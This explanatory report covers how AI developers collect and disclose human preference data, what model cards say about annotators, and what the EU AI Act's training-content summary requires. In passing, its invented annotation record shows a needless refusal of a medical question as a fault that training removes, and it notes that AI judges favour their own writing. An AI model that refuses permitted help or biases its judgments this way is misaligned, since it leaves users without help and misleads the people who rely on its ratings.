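# Disclosure of Training Data and Human Annotation under AI Transparency Rules

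## What are preference data, and what would it mean to disclose them?

Preference data record which of two or more answers a human or AI judge preferred. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models partly on these data. Preferences convey what a developer cannot easily write down as a rule, such as how blunt an answer should be, when to refuse, and which of two correct explanations is clearer. Developers publish little about these data, and some lawmakers and researchers want them to publish more. What they could publish depends on what the records contain and how a model learns from them.

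### From pre-training to post-training

A language model starts as a large set of random numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next word in a very large amount of text, and adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more likely. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing text but unreliable at anything else. If you ask it how to get red wine out of a carpet, it may explain, or it may produce more questions about stains, because web pages often list questions together.

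Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. Preference training typically follows. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists these as the key current methods.

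Preferences are useful even when people can write good answers for the model to copy, because judging is easier than writing, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most of us can tell which of two condolence letters is better, even though few of us could have written the better one.

### What one record contains

The record below is invented, but its parts are realistic. In it, an annotator (someone the developer or a contractor pays to judge answers) has read a prompt and two answers and picked one.

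| Part | Content | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "My mother has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets because they make her dizzy. Should I hide them in her food?" | The topics the developer trains on; a real family's affairs, if a user typed it; copyrighted text, if someone pasted it in |
| Answer A | "No. Secret doses could harm her, and the decision is hers. Ring her doctor, describe the dizziness and ask about other tablets." | How the model behaved at this point in training; text on which a competitor could train its own model |
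| Answer B | "I can't give medical advice. Please consult a professional." | Faults that the developer wanted to remove |
| Choice | A, much better | What the training rewards: here, help over caution |
| Annotator ID | 4471 | How quick, strict or consistent this person is, and the person's name if someone can match the number to a payroll |
| Instruction applied | "Rule 12: prefer safe, practical help to a refusal." | The developer's policy in its own words |

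Without the last row, the record doesn't show why Annotator 4471 ticked A. The annotator may believe in practical help, or may have ticked A only because Rule 12 required it. If the rule had been to refuse all questions about medication, the same person would have ticked B, and the training would have pushed the model the other way. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert still treats it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

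The choice shows only that the annotator preferred A to B. Both answers may be wrong, and the comparison can still be useful for training, so readers of a published dataset cannot assume that the developer endorses the chosen answers. Some detail is also lost in training. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly A to strongly B, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred.

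The two answers usually come from the model in training or a closely related one, because comparisons of answers from a model that responds differently help less. Preference data therefore become less useful as the model changes, and developers collect them in rounds. A developer disclosing a model's "preference data" may be describing a dozen batches gathered under successive versions of the instructions.

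### How a reward model learns from the records

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the records to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is often a language model with its last layer replaced. Training has to turn choices into numbers, and the usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

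P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a judge picks A. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge picks A 73 percent of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent.

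Training compares this prediction with the recorded choice. Annotator 4471 chose A, which the model had rated more likely, so the training step slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If she had chosen B, the step would have moved the scores in the opposite direction and by more, because the change is proportional to the probability the model had assigned to the rejected answer (0.27 for B, 0.73 for A). After many records, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices. The developer then has the main model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model towards answers that score highly.

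*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation, without implying that human values are a single number. It warns that the scores are poorly determined for answers unlike those in the data. According to Lambert, a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and format, as well as the annotator's culture and the screen she used.

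The greatest loss is information about disagreement among annotators. If 27 of every 100 annotators prefer B, the refusal, on principle, the data show the same 73 percent and the same gap of 1 as if every annotator wavered and picked B 27 percent of the time. Only annotator IDs, followed across many records, could distinguish a dissenting minority from noise, and the IDs are the part of the record with the strongest case for being kept private.

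Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the main model on the pairs themselves. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. These developers have preference data but no reward model to release.

### Other kinds of feedback

"Human feedback" can refer to several kinds of data, so a disclosure rule that used the phrase would have to define it. A written demonstration is an ideal answer that a person composes for the model to imitate, and it contains no comparison. A human preference is the kind of record shown in the table. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot provide less information, because each click rates a single answer and comes from an unpaid user who has seen no instructions. Companies may train on these ratings or only use them to measure how well a model is doing, and it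 is hard for outsiders to tell which.

AI feedback replaces the annotator with a model, which reads the two answers and picks one. People still write the model's instructions, so human judgment enters once, through those instructions, instead of through thousands of separate comparisons. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI preferences are consistent but have biases that the trained model then learns. One known bias is that models favor their own writing.

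Automatic checks require no preference judgments. If the task is to fix a bug, the developer runs the program's tests. If the prompt asks for a reply in lowercase, code can check for capitals. These checks work only when a task has a right answer, and most professional work doesn't have one. For tasks without one, developers now use rubrics, which are checklists that a person writes for a specific task and an AI grader applies.

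One worker may produce several of these kinds of data in an afternoon. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a former content marketer he calls Katya, who joined a project at the data company Mercor. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. This work produced prompts, demonstrations and rubrics, but no preference records. Managers referred to the company whose model Katya was training only as "the client."

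### How the balance has shifted

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, post-training relied mainly on human demonstrations and human preferences. By 2026, according to Lambert, AI-written answers had largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, and AI feedback had become the default substitute for human preferences. Cost explains much of this change. He estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and one AI preference less than a cent, so 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model.

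Lambert reports that the leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside those companies knows the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models. Early academic studies found that AI feedback could replace human feedback entirely, at least for chat, but later ones got better results by sending the hard cases to humans and the rest to a model.

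The larger change is towards tasks with graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, described a fast-growing trade in training environments. These are simulated websites, spreadsheets or code repositories in which a model attempts a task and a grader, usually automatic, scores the result. Most of the interviewees' estimates ranged from $200 to $2,000 per task. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labeled data and now sell environments as well. Scale AI, another large supplier, says nearly half of its new data projects involve environments, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

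People are still part of the process. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70 percent from a year earlier, and about 91 percent of that came from developers of AI models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). But more of the human judgment now goes into rubrics, tasks and graders, and less into choices between two responses, so a law that named only "preference data" would cover a shrinking share of that judgment.

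### Five levels of disclosure

A developer can reveal this material to very different depths, and "disclosing preference data" may refer to any of these:

1. Existence. The developer states that it trained the model on human preferences, and stops there.
2. Description. It gives the number of comparisons, the languages, the dates, the vendors, where the annotators live and what they earn. A description can be one line or twenty pages.
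3. Instructions. It publishes the document that contains Rule 12.
4. Sample. It shows some of the records.
5. Full dataset. It shows all of them.

The list runs roughly from the least exposing to the most, but a higher level need not include the lower ones. For example, a million choices without instructions would not solve the puzzle of annotator 4471. Instructions may offer the best balance of explanation and privacy, since one document explains many records and contains no private conversations. Developers rarely publish them, however. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but the file later disappeared; Lambert recovered it and hosts a copy. With samples, it matters who chooses the examples, because a developer will be tempted to pick good ones. A few full datasets exist, such as NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), but in 2026 Lambert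 knew of no open model that had been released with all of its human preference data and the methods of collecting them.

A developer could also release the reward model, which is trained on the preference judgments. Anyone who had it could score answers to new questions and check, for instance, whether replies in dialect score lower or flattering ones score higher. No description of the judgments allows this direct test of their effect. The model would not show who made the judgments, what rules they followed or what they were paid.

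### Disclosure to whom

The harm a disclosure can do depends on who receives it. Public disclosure reaches journalists, researchers, annotators and competitors, and nobody can take it back. A regulator such as the European Commission's AI Office can receive trade secrets and personal data under a duty of confidentiality, and can demand more if the first answer is inadequate, but outsiders then have to trust that it examined the material. Business customers, which build products on another company's model, have narrower needs. For example, a hospital that wants a Polish-language assistant would like to know whether any Polish speakers judged the model's answers. It can ask for that information in a contract, but the provider may agree only if the hospital is a large enough customer.

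So a rule has to specify how much must be disclosed and to whom. It might give the regulator the full dataset, customers the annotators' instructions, and everyone else a description. The EU's summary of training content, by contrast, is available to everyone.

### Why anyone asks

Copyright is the most common reason given for disclosing training data in general, because authors cannot object to the use of their work if they do not know about it. This reason is stronger for pre-training text than for preference records, where the answers come mostly from models. However, a prompt or a demonstration in those records can contain someone else's writing.

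Privacy is a more serious concern. On her second project, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practicing their English. Those people have an interest in knowing that strangers read and score what they type. Publishing the conversations in full would let even more strangers read them, so privacy favors describing the data over releasing them.

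Developers can disclose working conditions by reporting facts about contracts, pay and hours, without releasing any records. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that the outsourcing companies managing much of this labor have been accused of underpayment and wage theft. Katya, a journalist in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, labeled data on commission and found the competition for assignments exhausting. Her first project stopped two days after she began. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025), which scores what AI developers disclose, found that nearly all of them stayed opaque about data labor from one edition to the next.

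The remaining reason is specific to preference data, which record people's judgments about how a model should behave. Somebody decided that practical help is better than a refusal, and a model that millions of people consult now leans that way. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the annotators in the best-known early RLHF work were not representative and that the data were almost entirely in English. Those choices also affect users elsewhere. Some developers publish the behavior they intend, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, but Lambert observes that outsiders cannot check whether the annotators' instructions, the annotators' choices and the finished model's behavior agree.

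## What do model cards say about annotation?

Model cards typically contain at most a line or two about annotation. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, uses, tests and limits (developers call the long versions system cards). Large developers acknowledge in their cards that people judged the model's answers, but tend to leave out how many people did so, what instructions they followed and what they earned. Researchers developed formats for documenting all of this years ago, but developers don't have to use them.

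### The formats researchers proposed

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model. They worried that a model could perform well on average but badly for some people, as commercial face recognition did for darker-skinned women, so their card centers on test results broken down by group. Other sections cover the model's intended uses, ethical considerations and training data. The training data section includes an exemption: "May not be possible to provide in practice." Developers with proprietary data should still give basic details, such as how the data divide among groups of people.

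"Model Cards for Model Reporting" discusses annotation in one sentence. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report who annotated the data, the "instructions and compensation given to annotators", and how often the annotators agreed. But they assigned all of this to the dataset's documentation, which would be separate from the model card.

The datasheet was one candidate for that separate document. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where components such as capacitors come with a sheet describing how they behave. Their questions range from the reasons for creating a dataset to its maintenance. They ask who took part in collecting the data and "how were they compensated (e.g., how much were crowdworkers paid)?" They do not ask for the annotators' instructions, though a datasheet author could describe them under collection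 procedures.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions after trying them on product teams at two large American technology firms. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

The format for describing language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) asks the most about annotators as people: "What are the demographic characteristics of the annotators and annotation guideline developers?" Suggested answers include age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Including guideline developers matters for preference data because whoever wrote Rule 12 in the invented record above influenced the choice at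 least as much as Annotator 4471 did. The paper illustrates the format with a set of about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. The researchers who created that set picked expert annotators partly for their attitudes to feminism, which anyone training a filter on the labels would want to know.

The 2018 version of the data statement had no item on annotators' pay. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) added one, along with items for links to the annotators' guidelines and figures for agreement between annotators.

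| Format | Who annotated | Instructions | Pay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, 2018 | Left to the dataset's documentation | Left to the dataset's documentation | Left to the dataset's documentation | Left to the dataset's documentation |
| Datasheet, 2018 | "Who was involved in the data collection process" | No question | "how much were crowdworkers paid" | No question |
| Data statement, 2018 | Demographics of annotators and guideline writers | No item | No item | No item |
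| Data statement, 2021 | The same, plus the number of annotators | Link to the guidelines | Link to an account of compensation | Agreement figures |

The 2021 guide also tells authors to say so when they do not know something. Readers can then distinguish a developer that never recorded its annotators' ages from one that has the figures but prefers not to publish them.

These formats were designed for finished datasets with labels attached, not for preference data, which developers collect in rounds on answers from a model that keeps changing. Gebru and colleagues conceded that they would need different questions for datasets that change very often. A datasheet for preference data would have to add at least the version of the model that generated the answers and the version of the instructions that applied.

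### How developers fill in their cards

Model cards spread mainly through Hugging Face, where most developers of open models publish them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an early large-scale study of the cards' contents, found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022. That is 42.8 percent, although the paper's main text gives 44.2. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, so most of the models without cards had few users.

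The researchers then searched each card for keywords to see which sections its author had filled in. They found a filled-in training section in 74.3 percent of cards, limitations in 17.4 percent, evaluation in 15.4 percent and environmental impact in 2.0 percent.

The training section of a model card can consist entirely of technical settings. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in completed training sections by topic, they found settings such as batch size in 39.5 percent of the sections and a description of the training data in 32.7 percent. Since not every card had a completed training section, only about a quarter of all cards described the data. Some of those descriptions concerned steps such as converting the text to lowercase. Annotation did not emerge as a main topic, but few of these models would have had preference data to describe, because the researchers took their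 snapshot two months before ChatGPT appeared.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Liang's team counted obscure models too, so this does not show a rise from their 43 percent. Chae, Kim and colleagues also observed that many developers train their models on other models' preferences or feedback and rarely disclose this in any standard way. Someone who builds on such a model can't tell whether its refusals to answer certain questions came from its own developer or from another company's model.

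Newer studies find that somewhat more than a quarter of model cards give information about training data in general, but most still give none. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), in which people read the cards, found that nearly 68 percent gave no information about training data and about 85 percent left out the training process. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to check about 98,000 models and found the datasets field filled in for 39 percent. The software found information about training for none of them, but this is probably a fault in the software, since it also found no stated intended uses.

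These percentages depend on what a researcher counts as disclosure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats training data as partially disclosed even if the developer writes only "web data". By a similar standard, "human feedback" would count as partial disclosure of annotation.

### What the early papers disclosed

Developers used to publish much more, though in research papers rather than cards. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers named their annotation contractor, Scale AI, and printed the instructions in an appendix. They even reported that they agreed with Scale's annotators only 38 percent of the time on the sentiment task and 46 percent on one of the summarization tasks, where random guessing would have given 25 percent.

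A year later, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired, trained and surveyed its own annotators. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, and 21 people responded. The researchers reported that respondents covered a range of nationalities and ages but were more likely to be White and American.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is still a useful example of disclosure. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors as annotators, and the paper has appendices on their selection, demographics and instructions. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, to see whether the model pleased people who had not helped train it. This group agreed with one another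 slightly more often, at 77.3 percent.

The most informative detail in the paper is that annotators followed different instructions for training and evaluation. When producing training data, they were to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. In the final evaluation, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because OpenAI cared about those most. A reader who saw only the two sets of choices, without the instructions, might have concluded that the annotators had changed their minds.

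Other developers were similarly open. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind reported that all its participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. It tabulated their age, gender, ethnicity, household income, education and sexual orientation; 81 percent were White and 54 percent were women. Anthropic's disclosures that year were mainly about how it processed its data. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about this stage of training, Anthropic said it had discarded comparisons in which the crowd worker gave the weakest grade of preference. It had also first trained its reward models on comparisons from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, using users' upvotes in place of annotators' choices.

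Meta reported collecting more than 1 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) and explained its method clearly. The comparisons covered helpfulness and safety, and annotators followed Meta's own guidelines. As *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) summarizes the procedure, an annotator wrote a prompt, received two answers from different variants of the model, and chose one. The annotator then graded the choice on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of training to keep up with the changing model.

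Developers were probably this open partly for scientific reasons. At the time, they were trying to convince other researchers that training on human preferences worked, and agreement rates and annotator selection were part of the evidence. Once the method was standard and the data had become a competitive advantage, the same details were more useful to rivals and did less for the developer's reputation.

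### Four developers' recent cards

Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data" in its account of post-training, but gives no size, source or instructions for any of them. A later list of safety measures includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The critic is presumably another model, but the card doesn't define the term or state how much of the feedback came from it.

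The card's list of data sources includes users' interactions with Google's products, and data that Google acquires or generates in its business or gets "directly from its workforce". Preference records could fall under either heading, so a reader cannot tell whether the judges were employees, contractors at an outside vendor, or members of the public clicking a thumbs-up button. This disclosure is at the lowest of the five levels in the previous section, existence, although Google had published its annotators' household incomes three years earlier.

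Anthropic includes slightly more about people. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a short passage on crowd workers, whom the company reaches through data-work platforms. The workers select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces. But the passage contains no wages, headcount or countries, so nobody outside can check whether the platforms meet these standards.

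OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, mentions annotators in half a sentence. Its list of training data sources includes information that users, "human trainers" and researchers provide or generate. This puts paid annotators who rank answers in the same category as customers who type questions.

Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, publishes far more. The card for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of its OLMo 2 model links to the preference dataset, so anyone can read the pairs. This is the highest of the five levels. Ai2 can publish the preferences so freely partly because they come mainly from an AI judge, which leaves fewer private conversations to protect and no annotator IDs to remove.

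All developers, including the open ones, disclose least about pay. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) audited the cards of 26 models that can write code, including four OLMo models and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, and scored each card from 0 to 5 on 20 topics. A card gets one point for mentioning a topic and more for being specific, up to a link or figure that an outsider can check. All 26 cards scored 0 on fair wages, and the average for working conditions was 0.15.

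A language model did the scoring, but its scores exactly matched those of human readers 76 percent of the time and tended to be close otherwise. The larger difficulty is interpreting the scores. Xu and colleagues stress that they measure disclosure, not conduct. A zero on wages may mean that a developer underpaid people and hid it, paid them well and didn't mention it, or used AI judges instead of people.

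### Why a card can leave annotation out

Google has a reasonable defense for saying little about annotators in the Gemini model card, because model cards were designed for a different purpose. Mitchell and colleagues designed them to describe the trained model, including what it is for and how well it works for different people. They left the description of the data to datasheets and similar documents, and wrote that the card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. Google DeepMind describes its own cards as a source of essential information about limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and the Gemini card covers all three.

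This division of labor assumed that a second document would exist. That works for a public dataset, which has a web page and authors who can describe how they made it. But a preference dataset that never leaves the company has no such page, and the training-data section of the Gemini card does not link to a datasheet. The information that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in the second document then appears in neither document.

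Xu and colleagues followed the links from each model card to technical papers, dataset pages and code repositories. Including these documents raised the average score across all topics from 1.77 to 2.82, and the average for wages from 0 to 1.04. But 19 of the 26 models still had no information about wages in any of the documents, and 22 had none about working conditions. The scores may be slightly too low, because the researchers searched the technical papers by keyword and could have missed passages with unusual wording.

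A model card can describe how proprietary data were annotated without releasing the data. One of the two sample cards in Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal covers a publicly available tool for detecting toxic comments, which was trained on proprietary data. In a few lines, the card describes the sorts of forums the comments came from and their labeling by crowd workers, and includes the definition of "toxic" used for the labels. A chatbot's card could similarly include the main rules for choosing between answers.

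Developers can leave out a passage on annotation because model cards have no fixed form. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file whose author chooses which headings to keep, so a missing heading doesn't look like a refusal to answer, as an empty box on a compulsory form would. The EU's public summaries and the Foundation Model Transparency Index each use one set of questions for every developer, which makes gaps easier to see.

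A form alone would not be enough, though. Hugging Face provides a field for the carbon emissions of training, but Xu and colleagues found it absent from all 26 cards, even though some of the developers had published the figures in their papers. In the 2022 data, 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and Liang and colleagues concluded that software had written about 85 percent of those sections automatically. Developers disclosed emissions mostly when it took them no effort. Training software can't report what an outsourcing firm in another country paid its annotators, because someone has to get that information from the firm.

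Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and how much its documentation covered governance topics such as safety. The developer's identity did predict coverage. Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose by 29 percent in one batch, with no clear effect in the other, which included the Thanksgiving holiday. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so labor is a minor obstacle for a large company. Legal exposure is a more serious one. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could create legal risks for the company behind the data and accidentally release proprietary information.

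A developer that discloses its annotators' pay therefore takes on some risk for little benefit that anyone has been able to measure. The model card format also allows developers to say nothing about pay or to publish a flattering generality. Mitchell and colleagues recognized this weakness from the start. They wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommended third-party audits alongside it.

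## What does the EU AI Act require developers to publish?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish some of the information that is optional in model cards. Since August 2, 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market has had to publish a summary of its training content, using a form written by the European Commission. The form covers preference data, but requires so little detail that a developer could probably complete the relevant box in two sentences.

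### The duty and its purpose

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

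The requirement for a "sufficiently detailed" summary is vague, and Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, clarifies it only a little. Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The recital suggests that developers list the main datasets and describe other sources in a narrative, with due regard for trade secrets.

The recital also states that the summary's purpose is to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", enforce their rights under EU law. *Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) traces the duty to European Parliament amendments, made after organizations of authors and other rightholders raised concerns about AI training. The enforcement purpose suits a novelist who finds a pirate library in a summary, because she may have a legal claim. It is less suited to someone who wants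 to know why a chatbot refuses to discuss medication, since that person has no obvious right to enforce.

Developers of open-source models must publish the summary too. Article 53(2) exempts them only from two other documentation duties, and that exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

### Dates, fines and amendments

A developer that launches a model in the EU has to publish the summary by launch day. For the first year, until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could not enforce this rule. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027. They may omit information that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, provided they state and justify each gap. Some may need this exception for older rounds of preference data.

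*Article 101* of the Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

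The AI Office prefers to start enforcement with talks. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which concerns the most advanced models, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool it prefers to use. But Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, so an employee who knows that a summary is false can now report it.

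Amendments to the Act since 2025 have not changed the duty to publish a summary. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, was the first substantive amendment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It mainly postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition that incorporates the Omnibus, still contains the summary requirement.

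The Commission had also reserved the right to revise the form before enforcement began, but it seems not to have done so. In late August 2026, its French web page for the form, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still offered the original version.

### The Template, field by field

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on July 24, 2025. The template is the form developers fill in, and the notice explains it. Paragraph 13 of the notice is the most relevant to preference data, because it extends the summary to all stages of training, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". Preference data are used for alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends. A developer therefore cannot limit its summary to the web text used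 in pre-training.

| Section of the Template | What the developer provides | Where annotation could appear (explicit in 2.5 and 2.6, otherwise inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details | Nowhere |
| 1.2 Model | Name, version, launch date, and any model it modifies | Nowhere |
| 1.3 Overall data | Size in broad ranges, types of content, latest date, languages, other characteristics | Ratings or conversations, as a type of content |
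| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | Public preference datasets |
| 2.2.1 Licensed data | Yes or no, and whether text, image, audio or video | Unlikely |
| 2.2.2 Other private data from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Preference data from a data company |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers, dates, kinds of website, top 10 percent of domains | Upvotes on forums |
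| 2.4 User data | Yes or no, and the services that supplied the data | Prompts and thumbs-up clicks |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Yes or no, and the AI models that produced the data | AI feedback |
| 2.6 Other sources | Yes or no, and a narrative | Human labels and human feedback |
| 3 Data processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Nowhere |

Section 1.3 is unlikely to reveal much about annotation. The Commission's examples of text content include fiction, press publications and source code. A developer could add "ratings of chatbot answers", but a general description doesn't need it. The size ranges are also very wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes. A developer with 5 trillion tokens of text could collect a hundred times more preference data than its rivals and still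 tick the same box. Another field covers demographic characteristics of the data, if the developer has that information readily available. This is the closest the Template comes to a question about annotators, but a developer could reasonably answer it with facts about web pages alone.

In Section 2.4, the developer answers yes or no to whether it trained the model on people's interactions with its AI models, and separately to whether it used interactions with its other services. Thumbs-up clicks presumably count as interactions, so a "no" would mean that the company had not trained the model on users' ratings, but a "yes" wouldn't show whether it had used the ratings, the prompts or both.

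Section 2.5 includes "AI feedback through reinforcement learning". If the model giving the feedback is a general-purpose model on the market, the developer has to name it and link to its summary. For any other model, including the developer's own unreleased models, the developer has to provide some information about it. But the section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". If a model picks the best of ten answers and the developer trains only on that one, it is debatable whether the model has given feedback or cleaned the data.

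Human feedback belongs mainly in Section 2.6, where the examples include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The developer ticks yes or no and, if yes, writes a narrative description of the sources and the data. The European Commission sets no minimum length for this description and lists no required facts. The description in Section 2.2.2, by contrast, should at least indicate the type of media, the nature of the content and, where relevant, the languages.

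These two sections require developers to disclose more about AI judges than about human ones. If a developer got half its comparisons from another company's chatbot and half from Mercor's contractors, it would have to name the chatbot but could probably leave out Mercor.

Section 2.6 covers any data that fit nowhere else, so it should include rubrics and written tasks as well as preference data.

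It is unclear how short the narrative can be. A developer might write only, "Paid contractors compared answers from our model, mainly in English." The AI Office could object that this gives too little detail, because paragraph 25 requires providers to report in good faith and in an accurate and comprehensive manner. But *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that the Commission has not indicated how to assess whether a summary is transparent and useful enough.

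### A preference dataset too small to name

Developers sometimes train on preference datasets that others have published, and these belong in Section 2.1. They must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it exceeds 3 percent of all public data of the same type (text, for example) used in training. They measure size after filtering and may not split a dataset to get under the threshold.

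If a model's public text datasets total 5 trillion tokens, the 3 percent threshold is 150 billion tokens. A preference dataset among them with 100,000 comparisons of about 1,000 tokens each has about 100 million tokens, or 1/1,500 of the threshold. The developer only has to include it in a general description of all its smaller public datasets.

The 3 percent rule makes sense for copyright, where the amount of someone's work in the training data matters. It also keeps the list short, because at most 33 text datasets can exceed the threshold. But size is a poor guide to how much a dataset affects a model's behavior. A hundred million tokens of ordinary web text would probably make no noticeable difference to a model of this size, while the same amount of preference data could change when it refuses and how bluntly it answers.

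The rule for scraped data goes much further down the scale. Developers must list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Suppose this developer also scraped 5 trillion tokens of text from 2 million websites. It would have to list 200,000 of them. The smallest site on the list could not have supplied more than 25 million tokens, because 200,000 sites of that size would already account for the full 5 trillion. So the developer would have to name a knitting forum at the bottom of the list but not a preference dataset at least four times its size. (A small or medium-sized company would list only 1,000 sites, because its limit is 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.)

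The 3 percent rule affects companies that modify someone else's model differently. If the changes are large enough to make the company the provider of a new model, its summary covers only the data it used for the modification. With 1 billion tokens of public text, its threshold would be 30 million tokens. It would then have to name the same preference dataset, which the original model's developer could leave out even though that model may have far more users.

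### Cases the wording leaves open

Some kinds of annotation fit more than one section of the Template, or arguably none. The notice does not resolve these cases, so classifying them requires interpretation.

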